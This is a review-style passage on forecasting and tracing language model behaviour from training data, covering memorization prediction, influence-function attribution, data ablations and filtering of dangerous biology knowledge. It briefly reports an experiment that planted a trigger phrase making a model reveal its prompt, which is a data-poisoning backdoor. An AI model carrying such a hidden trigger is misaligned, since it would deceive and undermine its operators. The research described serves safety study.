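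The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of accuracy that Gottesman and colleagues tried, but it did not fully determine what the models learned. Between checkpoints, their largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 such passages and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. Among the most frequent facts, it did better on those that the text stated with explicit names rather than pronouns or descriptions.

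Whether a model answers a factual question correctly can also depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions using different names for the same person or thing. The largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters) correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name, exactly one of the two answers was correct in 23.7% of pairs. A forecaster who counted all mentions of Guetta, under either name, would give both questions the same probability of a correct answer.

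### Forecasting which passages a model will memorize

Verbatim memorization seems like an ideal case for forecasting from data, because the output is a copy of text in the corpus. It also matters because a model may output private information it has memorized. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) studied memorization in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models trained on the same sequences in the same order, and the developers published the data, the order and many checkpoints.

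The researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted the sequence as memorized if the model's next 32 tokens exactly matched the original. They checked only the first 64 tokens of each sequence, because running the whole corpus through a model once would have taken about a third as much compute as training it.

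The researchers predicted that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorize any sequence that a smaller Pythia model had memorized. They also tried using the large model's early checkpoints to predict what its final version would memorize. They scored the forecasts by precision, the share of predicted sequences that the final model did memorize, and recall, the share of memorized sequences that they had predicted.

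| Model used for the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12 billion parameters, 16% of the way through training | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12 billion parameters, 72% of the way through | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12 billion parameters, 86% of the way through | 0.943 | 0.916 |

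High precision is of limited use to a developer who wants to protect private data. Suppose the large model will memorize 100 passages that contain personal details. If the figures in the table hold for these passages, the 1.4-billion-parameter model will flag about 60 passages, including about 55 of the 100. If the developer removes the flagged passages, the large model will still be able to recite the other 45 or so. With the 70-million-parameter model, about 80 would remain.

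Good recall took a lot of compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the 6.9-billion-parameter model needed more than half as much as the model whose behavior it was supposed to predict, and it still missed a fifth of the memorized sequences. Forecasts from checkpoints missed less than a tenth only when training was nearly finished. Biderman and colleagues called their findings from checkpoints "largely negative results". They drew more optimistic conclusions in an earlier draft because an error in the analysis code made recall look substantially higher.

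The researchers needed the corpus to choose prompts and check for matches, but their rule ignored what the text said and how often it appeared. The study therefore did not test how well someone could forecast memorization by reading the passages. The researchers suggested that future work look for properties of the text that predict memorization.

### Repetition, order and interference

Repetition is the most obvious such property. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a way to train models with an adjustable pressure to memorize. At every setting, the models predicted the endings of frequent sequences better than those of rare ones. But their average error was lower for rare sequences under strong pressure (29.69) than for frequent sequences with no pressure (32.40). The training method can therefore affect how well a model predicts a passage more than repetition does.

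In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how behavior develops during training. From their review of research on memorization, they conclude that models usually need to see a passage repeatedly before they can recite it, citing findings from the Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues built to study memorization. Some passages that models seem to memorize after one exposure follow a common template, so the model can reconstruct them without having stored them.

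The order of the data also matters. Pythia's developers had predicted that models would be more likely to memorize data from late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later work with better methods found one. For example, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found stronger signs of memorization for sequences from a model's second pass through its data than for those from the first. This is a problem for the 2023 forecasting paper's suggestion that developers could put sensitive text early in training and check soon afterward whether the model had memorized it, because moving the text would change how likely the model is to memorize it.

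Repetition and order still leave some cases unexplained, because Pythia models memorized some sequences that appear five times or fewer and failed to memorize others that appear more often. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tried to explain this by measuring how each update to the weights changes the model's error on a particular sequence:

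change in error = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ describes how the error on the sequence responds to changes in the weights, and u is the update that training subtracts from the weights. The length ‖Φ‖ measures how sensitive that error is to the weights, and ‖u‖ measures the size of the update. The cosine measures how closely Φ and u align. The update helps the model reproduce the sequence if the cosine is positive and makes the model forget it if the cosine is negative.

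Memorized sequences had higher alignment with the updates they produced. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, alignment averaged roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized sequences, 0.25 for rare ones, and about 0.18 for sequences the model did not memorize. Updates from other training data had little effect on the rare memorized sequences but tended to erase the frequent ones, which may be why the model had to see those many times. Whether the model retains a passage thus depends partly on the rest of the corpus, which a count of that passage does not measure.

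Eichin and colleagues then used these measurements and the model's error on each sequence to predict memorization. A simple classifier was 90.6% accurate at step 10,000 and 96.1% at step 40,000, a little over a quarter of the way through training. They chose equal numbers of frequent and rare sequences for both the memorized and unmemorized groups, so the classifier could not rely on frequency alone.

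This is progress, but the test was much easier than forecasting for a whole corpus. It used only 128 sequences, half of which the model had memorized. Suppose a model memorizes 100 sequences out of 10,000, and the classifier mislabels 3.9% of the memorized sequences and 3.9% of the rest. It would identify 96 of the 100, but would also flag about 386 sequences the model had not memorized, so only about one in five flagged sequences would be memorized. Eichin and colleagues say that computing their measurements for all of Pythia's data is infeasible, and describe the classifier as a proof of concept.

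They also found that between 10% and 20% of the sequences they drew from the 2023 list of memorized text failed the same test when they repeated it, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. A prediction about whether a model has memorized a sequence could therefore be right on one machine and wrong on another.

In June 2026, before Eichin and colleagues' work appeared, Biderman and colleagues reviewed attempts to predict, without fully training a large model, which specific sequences it will memorize. They wrote that "the core question is still open". Eichin and colleagues' results make such predictions look more achievable, but do not yet provide a method that a developer could run on a full corpus.

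### Averages and single cases

The same counts can be very useful for predicting a model's accuracy on a large group of questions but almost useless for predicting whether it will answer a particular one correctly. Suppose that half the questions in a test have about ten relevant documents and half have about 10,000, and that a model answers 25% and 55% of them correctly, respectively, roughly as BLOOM did. Without the counts, a forecaster's best option is to give every question a 40% chance of being answered correctly, for a Brier score of 0.24. With the counts, the forecaster can give 25% or 55% instead, but this improves the Brier score only to about 0.22 and gives an AUROC of about 0.66.

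Now suppose the forecaster has to predict the model's average on 1,000 of the frequent questions. If the model's successes are independent of each other, a forecast of 55% will be within about three percentage points of the result 95% of the time, because the errors on single questions mostly cancel out.

In Nishida and colleagues' data, frequency only weakly predicts whether a model will answer a single question correctly. Across ten open models, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of how often the subject appears in the corpus was about 0.15 to 0.22, so frequency accounted for only 2% to 5% of the variation. They counted mentions of the subject alone, and counts of the subject and answer together would probably predict accuracy better. But when they grouped the questions by frequency, average accuracy was clearly higher in the more frequent groups.

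A forecaster may not need the model's own corpus to predict its average accuracy on trivia questions. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each question in five corpora and found that the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They also estimated counts for GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI has not released, by scaling up counts from a small open corpus, and saw much the same trend. Memorization is different, because two corpora can have similar numbers of documents about Dante without having the same passages. To predict whether a model will recite a particular passage, a forecaster has to know that the passage was in its training data. The Pythia researchers knew this for every sequence but still could not reliably tell which ones the model would memorize.

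## Can a behavior be traced back to the training data that caused it?

Corpus counts can explain why a model does better on some groups of questions than on others, but rarely why it gave a particular answer. When a chatbot insults a user, its developer might want to know which of the billions of documents in the corpus led to the insult. The developer could then remove those documents, or expect similar behavior from the next model trained on them.

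Some tools search the corpus for text that resembles the output, which *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls corroborative attribution. Others estimate how the output would have changed if the model had trained without particular documents, which the paper calls contributive attribution. The two methods can give very different answers, because the documents that resemble an output aren't necessarily the ones that helped cause it.

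### Finding text that resembles an output

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a corpus of trillions of tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. To look up a phrase, a program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and repeats this on the remaining half. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, this would take only about 43 steps.

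*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the procedure with a model's answer about the singer Celine Dion. From the start of each word in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that appears in the corpus. It adjusts runs that would break a word and drops any run that lies inside a longer one. The remaining runs include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The tool then retrieves documents that contain these runs and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher when they share many words with the query, especially rare ones.

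A match proves that the words are in the corpus, which is useful to someone who suspects a model copied a passage, but it does not prove that the passage caused the output. A phrase like "performing at a young age" probably appears in thousands of documents, and the model might well have written it even if any one of them had been missing.

Exact matching also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming variables and other identifiers. It scored searches by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the true source comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the points. OLMoTrace scored higher than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on snippets of more than 15. Each new name breaks the match,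 leaving short pieces that many files share.

### Estimating what caused an output

The most direct way to find out whether a document caused a behavior is to retrain the model without that document. Doing this for every document in a large corpus would take too much compute. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

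Suppose training finds the weights θ that minimize the average loss on n examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures the model's error on example z. At the minimum, a small change in the weights no longer reduces the average loss, so the average gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0

Now give one example, z, a little extra weight, ε. The minimum moves to a new place, where

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

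Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the weights move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing z means reducing its weight from 1/n to zero, so ε = −1/n. For any measurement f of the model, such as the probability of a particular answer, the estimate is therefore

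change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The estimate is large when z pushes the weights in a direction that affects f and the rest of the data only weakly constrain the weights in that direction.

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight, θ. The training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 5. The formula estimates how removing 9 would change f, which here is θ itself, so ∇f = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The estimated change is 1/3 × (−4), or about −1.33, but the true change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

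The estimate is too small because it extends the initial slope in a straight line, while each equal reduction in the weight on 9 actually moves the mean more than the last. If 9 counts half as much as the other numbers, the mean is 10.5/2.5 = 4.2, so the first half of the removal lowers the mean by 0.8 and the second half by 1.2. In the formula, H still includes the curvature that 9 contributes, which is a third of the total. Dividing −1.33 by the remaining two-thirds gives the exact change, −2.

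With 3,000 numbers instead of three, the estimate would fall short by only about 0.03%. The error for a single document in a large corpus should be tiny, but it can be large when a developer removes many documents at once. Influence functions also assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these assumptions rarely hold for modern neural networks.

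### Making the estimates affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns, which is far too large to compute, let alone invert. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues made influence functions practical for large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer of the model separately and assumes that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs, so it can replace one huge matrix per layer with two small ones. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. The two small matrices together have about 34 million.

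Researchers have used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, according to *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), but the method is still slow. The paper reports that scoring 1 billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on one high-end chip. At that rate, scoring Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 98 years on one chip, although a developer could divide the work among thousands of chips.

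*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computation needed by compressing the gradients. It multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into thousands while roughly preserving how closely any two gradients align. It then uses a small matrix computed from the compressed gradients in place of the Hessian. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) refined this approach in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, also scales every gradient to the same length so that long or unusual documents don't dominate the results. They stored 65,536 numbers for each of the 365 million passages in the C4 web corpus, which took 87 terabytes, and could reuse them for any question.

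Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid gradients altogether. Researchers train many models on different random subsets of the data and record a measurement of each one, such as its loss on a test question. They then fit a regression:

predicted f = b + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + βₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is the estimated effect of including it. Olmo 3's developers used a similar idea to choose their data mix, but with whole sources instead of single examples. Datamodels give some of the best estimates, but Chang and colleagues regard them as impractical for the pretraining of large language models, since even one training run is expensive. Park and colleagues also write that methods that need little compute can be inaccurate, while accurate ones can require training thousands of models.

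### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually check these methods with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They draw random subsets of the training data, each missing, say, 1% of the examples, and train a model on each subset. They then measure each model's loss on a test example. The LDS is the rank correlation between these losses and the ones the method predicted. It is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance. Since only the order counts, a method can score well even if the changes it predicts are ten times too large.

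*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reported the biggest recent improvement. Its method works backward through every training step to calculate exactly how a slight change in each example's weight would have affected the finished model, rather than approximating the influence function at the end of training. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma-2B and removed random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best alternative scored 0.25. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while the other methods got even the order of magnitude wrong.

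MAGIC did this partly by answering a narrower question. Training involves chance, so the expected error of any prediction f̂ has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better attribution method can reduce only the part of the error that comes from the gap between its prediction and the average outcome. The rest comes from variation among models trained on the same data, which no attribution method can remove. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues criticize traditional methods for not accounting for this variation properly. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminated the variation by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. Their method, MAGIC, therefore predicts how one particular run would have turned out without some of its data, rather than how a new run will turn out.

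MAGIC also works only if training is "smooth", meaning that small changes in the weight given to training examples have roughly proportional effects. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and apply MAGIC from that point, but it then can't trace anything to the data used in those steps. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as researchers remove more data, because it extends a slope in a straight line, as in the example of 2, 4 and 9. Tracing each output takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, so tracing 1,000 outputs would take as much as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. With TRAK or EK-FAC, the computation would hardly grow with the number of outputs.

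*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on whole training runs, using small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic problems. For a model with 86 million parameters, the numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, more than a standard 32-bit number can hold, and 44.7% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Capping the numbers kept them finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, about what chance would produce. MAGIC did much better over short stretches of training, scoring between 0.86 and 0.99 in four windows of 100 steps each for a model with 152 million parameters.

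Deng and colleagues studied why methods that follow training step by step make errors. One cause was that the formulas were designed for a simple training algorithm, while most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates according to its recent gradients. Correcting this for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, raised the correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.48 to 0.84. Most of the remaining error came from straight-line approximation, which gets worse with larger updates and with more steps between an example and the end of training. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with updates 12 times larger, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.28. This suggests that tracing a behavior to pretraining data would be difficult, because pretraining involves large updates and many steps.

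*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on larger models. The researchers trained three existing models a little further on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the actual changes in loss. A dash means the method needed more memory than the researchers' single chip had. AdamW-influence is the corrected method from Deng and colleagues.

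| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, compressed | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

These correlations are high enough to be useful, but the small amount of training made the test easier. The models trained for only 16 steps, on about 65,000 tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 90 million times as large.

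### What tracing has revealed

Even imperfect estimates can show that a model depends on unexpected data. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They used TrackStar to estimate which ten passages most influenced the model on each fact. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten stated the fact. BM25, which only matches words, returned at least one such passage for 84.5%.

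The passages that stated the fact were often not the ones that affected the model most. Chang and colleagues measured a retrieved passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step and checking how much the probability of the right answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the ones TrackStar chose had more effect than even those the dataset marked as stating the fact.

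Many influential passages seem to have helped the model guess. For its correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For its correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia. A forecaster who looked only for documents about Shumye would have missed this way of reaching the right answer. But some passages were noise. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage was from a page about a comics podcast.

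There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, testing with one more training step measures how a passage would affect the finished model, not what it did when the model first trained on it. Facts that the model learned early may leave little trace in the final gradients. Second, the ranking of the methods changes from study to study. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ran a similar test on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. Training on the ten sequences that BM25 ranked highest changed the likelihood of the model's output by 57%. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 8.9%, about the same as random sequences (8.8%). Berdoz and colleagues left out one of TrackStar's adjustments, which may partly explain its small effect.

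Attribution methods can also fail as the corpus grows. Chang and colleagues found that one such method, TRAK, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when finding the right sentence among about 300 candidates, but only 0.001 among 19.6 million.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared factual recall with reasoning in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much documents containing 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the models' answers. The documents that influenced answers to factual questions mostly differed from question to question. For simple mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code.

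Someone predicting whether a model can answer a factual question should look for training documents about that fact. To predict whether it can solve a type of problem, they should look for demonstrations of the method, even ones with different numbers. The evidence for this is limited because, according to Chang and colleagues, earlier studies of large models, including this one, covered fewer than 100 model outputs and only a small part of the pretraining data.

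Researchers can also trace part of a model, rather than an output, back to training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the origins of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the prompt. If "AB" appeared earlier, an induction head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". The most influential training samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and even meaningless strings. Few people reading the corpus would have guessed that these samples were the source of a useful skill, and a developer might well have filtered them out as junk.

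Chen, Luo and Pan confirmed this by retraining models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential samples (at most 10% of the data) delayed or weakened the induction heads, while repeating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. But all the models ended up with induction heads of similar strength, because they could eventually learn the same skill from the rest of the corpus. A document can therefore affect training even if removing it makes no lasting difference to the model.

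### Removing the sources of toxic language

Coalson and colleagues tested whether attribution could help a developer remove an unwanted behavior. They trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed most to toxic language. They then removed those documents and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the data reduced toxicity by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

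One problem was that high-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity. Another was that most of a long document can be harmless even if one sentence is toxic. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each document's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. They also scored individual tokens instead of whole documents, and selected up to 2% of the tokens, concentrating on documents with many high-scoring tokens and including the words next to each one. They then trained the model to make the selected tokens less likely, instead of deleting them.

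This worked far better. The researchers generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

| Training data or method | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Original data | 56.0% |
| Removing documents that contain banned words | 39.0% |
| Removing documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 30.4% |
| Suppressing tokens chosen by attribution | 5.4% |

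The success does not show that attribution found the causes of toxicity better than reading the documents would have. When researchers used a classifier to flag documents by their content and replaced those documents with clean text, toxicity fell by almost half. Removing the top 10% of documents by influence reduced it much less, though the comparison isn't exact because those documents were removed rather than replaced. The token method also trains the model to avoid the chosen tokens, which is a stronger intervention than deleting them. To find out how much attribution contributed, researchers would need to suppress tokens in the same way but choose them with a classifier that takes little compute. Matlin and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether attribution would beat such a classifier once the compute needed to find the tokens is included.

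The model's other abilities also declined, slightly at 160 million parameters and more at larger sizes. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 22.2. The researchers suspect that the larger models declined more because they had too little training data.

### From explanation to prediction

Attribution usually starts with a behavior already observed, so it is more a way to explain behavior than to predict it. Matlin and colleagues, who want developers to use attribution when choosing pretraining data, warn against confusing explanation with prediction. They distinguish five questions that need different evidence.

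| Question | Evidence needed | What the evidence does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Estimates of influence on a stated behavior | That the same data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the influential data, including rival explanations | That the model really depends on the pattern people noticed |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on new evidence | That predicting influence scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
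| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and checks for side effects | That the explanation was right, or that the change will work elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's internal computation? | A separately tested account linking data, internals and behavior | That the account shows how best to choose data in future |

Most tracing results bear on the questions in the top two rows. For example, the link between the name Alemayehu and Addis Ababa is a plausible explanation of one influence score, but nobody has shown that the model would have answered differently without such documents. Coalson and colleagues' experiment belongs mainly in the fourth row. Their intervention worked, but that does not prove that the tokens they chose caused the toxicity in the original model.

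The best methods are very accurate at predicting the effect of a small change to the data when a developer can repeat a short training run exactly. They are much less reliable when the developer is planning a new run. Lee and colleagues scored how much the same blocks of text helped in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms. The correlation between the rankings from different runs was never higher than 0.09. A block that appeared to help in one run was no more likely than chance to be among the most helpful in another.

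Broader patterns did carry over from run to run. Worked arithmetic examples and simple sums were more likely than other data to have large effects, whether helpful or harmful. Lee and colleagues then removed one kind of data at a time from later training. The model solved none of 200 test problems without the worked examples, compared with 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of random data. It solved 126 without the simple sums. But the worked examples used the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to present its answers. Coalson and colleagues found that patterns can also carry over between models of different sizes. Toxic tokens chosen with the smallest Pythia model worked about as well on larger models as tokens chosen with the larger models themselves. Attribution may therefore show developers which kinds of text matter, even if they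 can't trust its ranking of individual documents.

Attribution might also help people forecast how a model will respond to new prompts. Based on the findings of Ruis and colleagues, a forecaster could find the training documents that demonstrate a method, then predict that the model can solve other problems that use it. To test this, researchers could give one group of forecasters the influential documents and another group only the model's past answers, then compare their predictions on new problems. None of these studies made that comparison, so they do not show that attribution makes people better forecasters.

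Attribution methods require access to the training data, because otherwise there are no examples to score. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied outsiders who knew little about a model but were assumed to have all its training data. Outsiders without the model's weights could train a substitute model on the data and use that for tracing. This worked fairly well if the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, even at a different size, but failed if the architecture was different. Outsiders don't have the training data for most leading commercial models, so they could not use these methods on them even with unlimited computing power.

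Matlin and colleagues propose a test of whether attribution is worth the computing power for developers. One group of researchers would use attribution to find properties that make text useful, then select new training data by those properties. Another group would select data with tools that need less computing power, such as quality classifiers, and use the savings for more training or experiments. Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted if attribution did not produce better models with the same total computing power.

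## When developers change the data, does behavior change as expected?

Attribution methods estimate how a model would change if its developer changed the data. Researchers can test this directly with a data ablation, in which they remove, add or replace some of the data, train again, and compare the two models. They usually expect a certain effect, so ablations also show how reliable such expectations are.

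### What an ablation can establish

An ablation is stronger evidence than a correlation because it can rule out other explanations. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents and retrained their model, accuracy fell on the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the drop.

The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the model's design, its size, the amount of training and the test. But researchers who delete text must either train on less text or add other text in its place, and either choice may affect the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous biology and replaced some of them with other scientific text so that the model would still see a similar amount of science.

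Chance also creates small differences between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of s, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters three times on each corpus and found that s could be as high as 2 percentage points on most tests. If s is 2 points, the gap between two runs would have to exceed about 5.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

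Repeating the runs would solve this problem but is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) estimate that training one model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000, and they could not afford to repeat each run. The *DataDecide* experiments took about 820,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at the same hourly price. Ablations on post-training data, such as those used to develop the open assistant Tülu 3, are cheaper because they start from an existing model.

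### Ten experiments in one training run

Running several experiments in one training run can reduce the cost. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments built into the data. Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. They compared the retrained model with the original OLMo 2 model, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the changes.

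This works only if the experiments don't affect each other's results. Let Yᵢ be the result of experiment i, such as the model's score on a certain test. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ(experiment i alone) has the same distribution as Yᵢ(experiment i plus any of the others)

Checking this fully would take a training run for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead trained a checkpoint of the original model for a few more steps, replacing about 1% of the data with the data from one experiment. They then measured the results of all ten experiments, and repeated the procedure with the data from each of the other nine.

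The researchers first checked whether this method could detect interference by trying it on common benchmarks, which they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised the score on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects of their own experiments on one another, although the method did not suit the one on verbatim memorization. A short test like this could also miss interactions that build up slowly over a full training run.

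Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five got the same general result as the originals. In one, the researchers added benchmark questions with their answers to the training data. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point with four copies of each question and by 19 points with 144 copies. The earlier study also found gains, but larger ones. In another, the researchers trained the model to reveal its prompt whenever it saw a trigger phrase, and it revealed the prompt much more often with the phrase than without it.

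In the memorization experiment, the model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although those exact passages were not in its training data. A forecaster who searched the data for them and found nothing would have wrongly concluded that the model could not recite them.

The effect of a data change also depended on the size of the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training data with artificial arithmetic word problems, which made the model much better at them, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. They made the same change for models of three other sizes. The ability appeared in the models with at least 546 million parameters but not in the one with 179 million.

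In a different kind of experiment, the researchers decided in advance how well the model should know some invented facts. Every 1,000 steps, they measured how probable the model considered these facts and adjusted how often the facts appeared in the data. The target probability was 0.08, and the final probability was 0.05. The researchers could therefore steer the model toward the target without knowing beforehand how many repetitions it would need.

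Apart from these targeted effects, the model changed very little. It answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that changing a large part of the data could alter the model's general behavior, which would affect the results of the other experiments. The method is therefore best suited to small changes with narrow effects.

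### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers who want a model to know a lot about science but little that would help someone build a weapon can delete documents about the dangerous topics before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the weaker version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and kept those it classified as harmless.

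The filtered models knew much less about the target topics. When the researchers had models rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because such questions often contain clues to the answer. Always choosing the longest answer would have been right 46% of the time in the original test, though the researchers' version left out the questions that were easiest to guess. The researchers saw no overall decline in the models' abilities outside biology.

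The change also lasted. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Someone who knew about the filtering could correctly predict what the model had not learned, but would be wrong to conclude that it could not help with the topic.

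Another data change did not work as expected. The researchers reasoned that if removing correct information helped, adding incorrect information should help even more. They had a language model rewrite scientific papers with errors and mixed these into the last part of training. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

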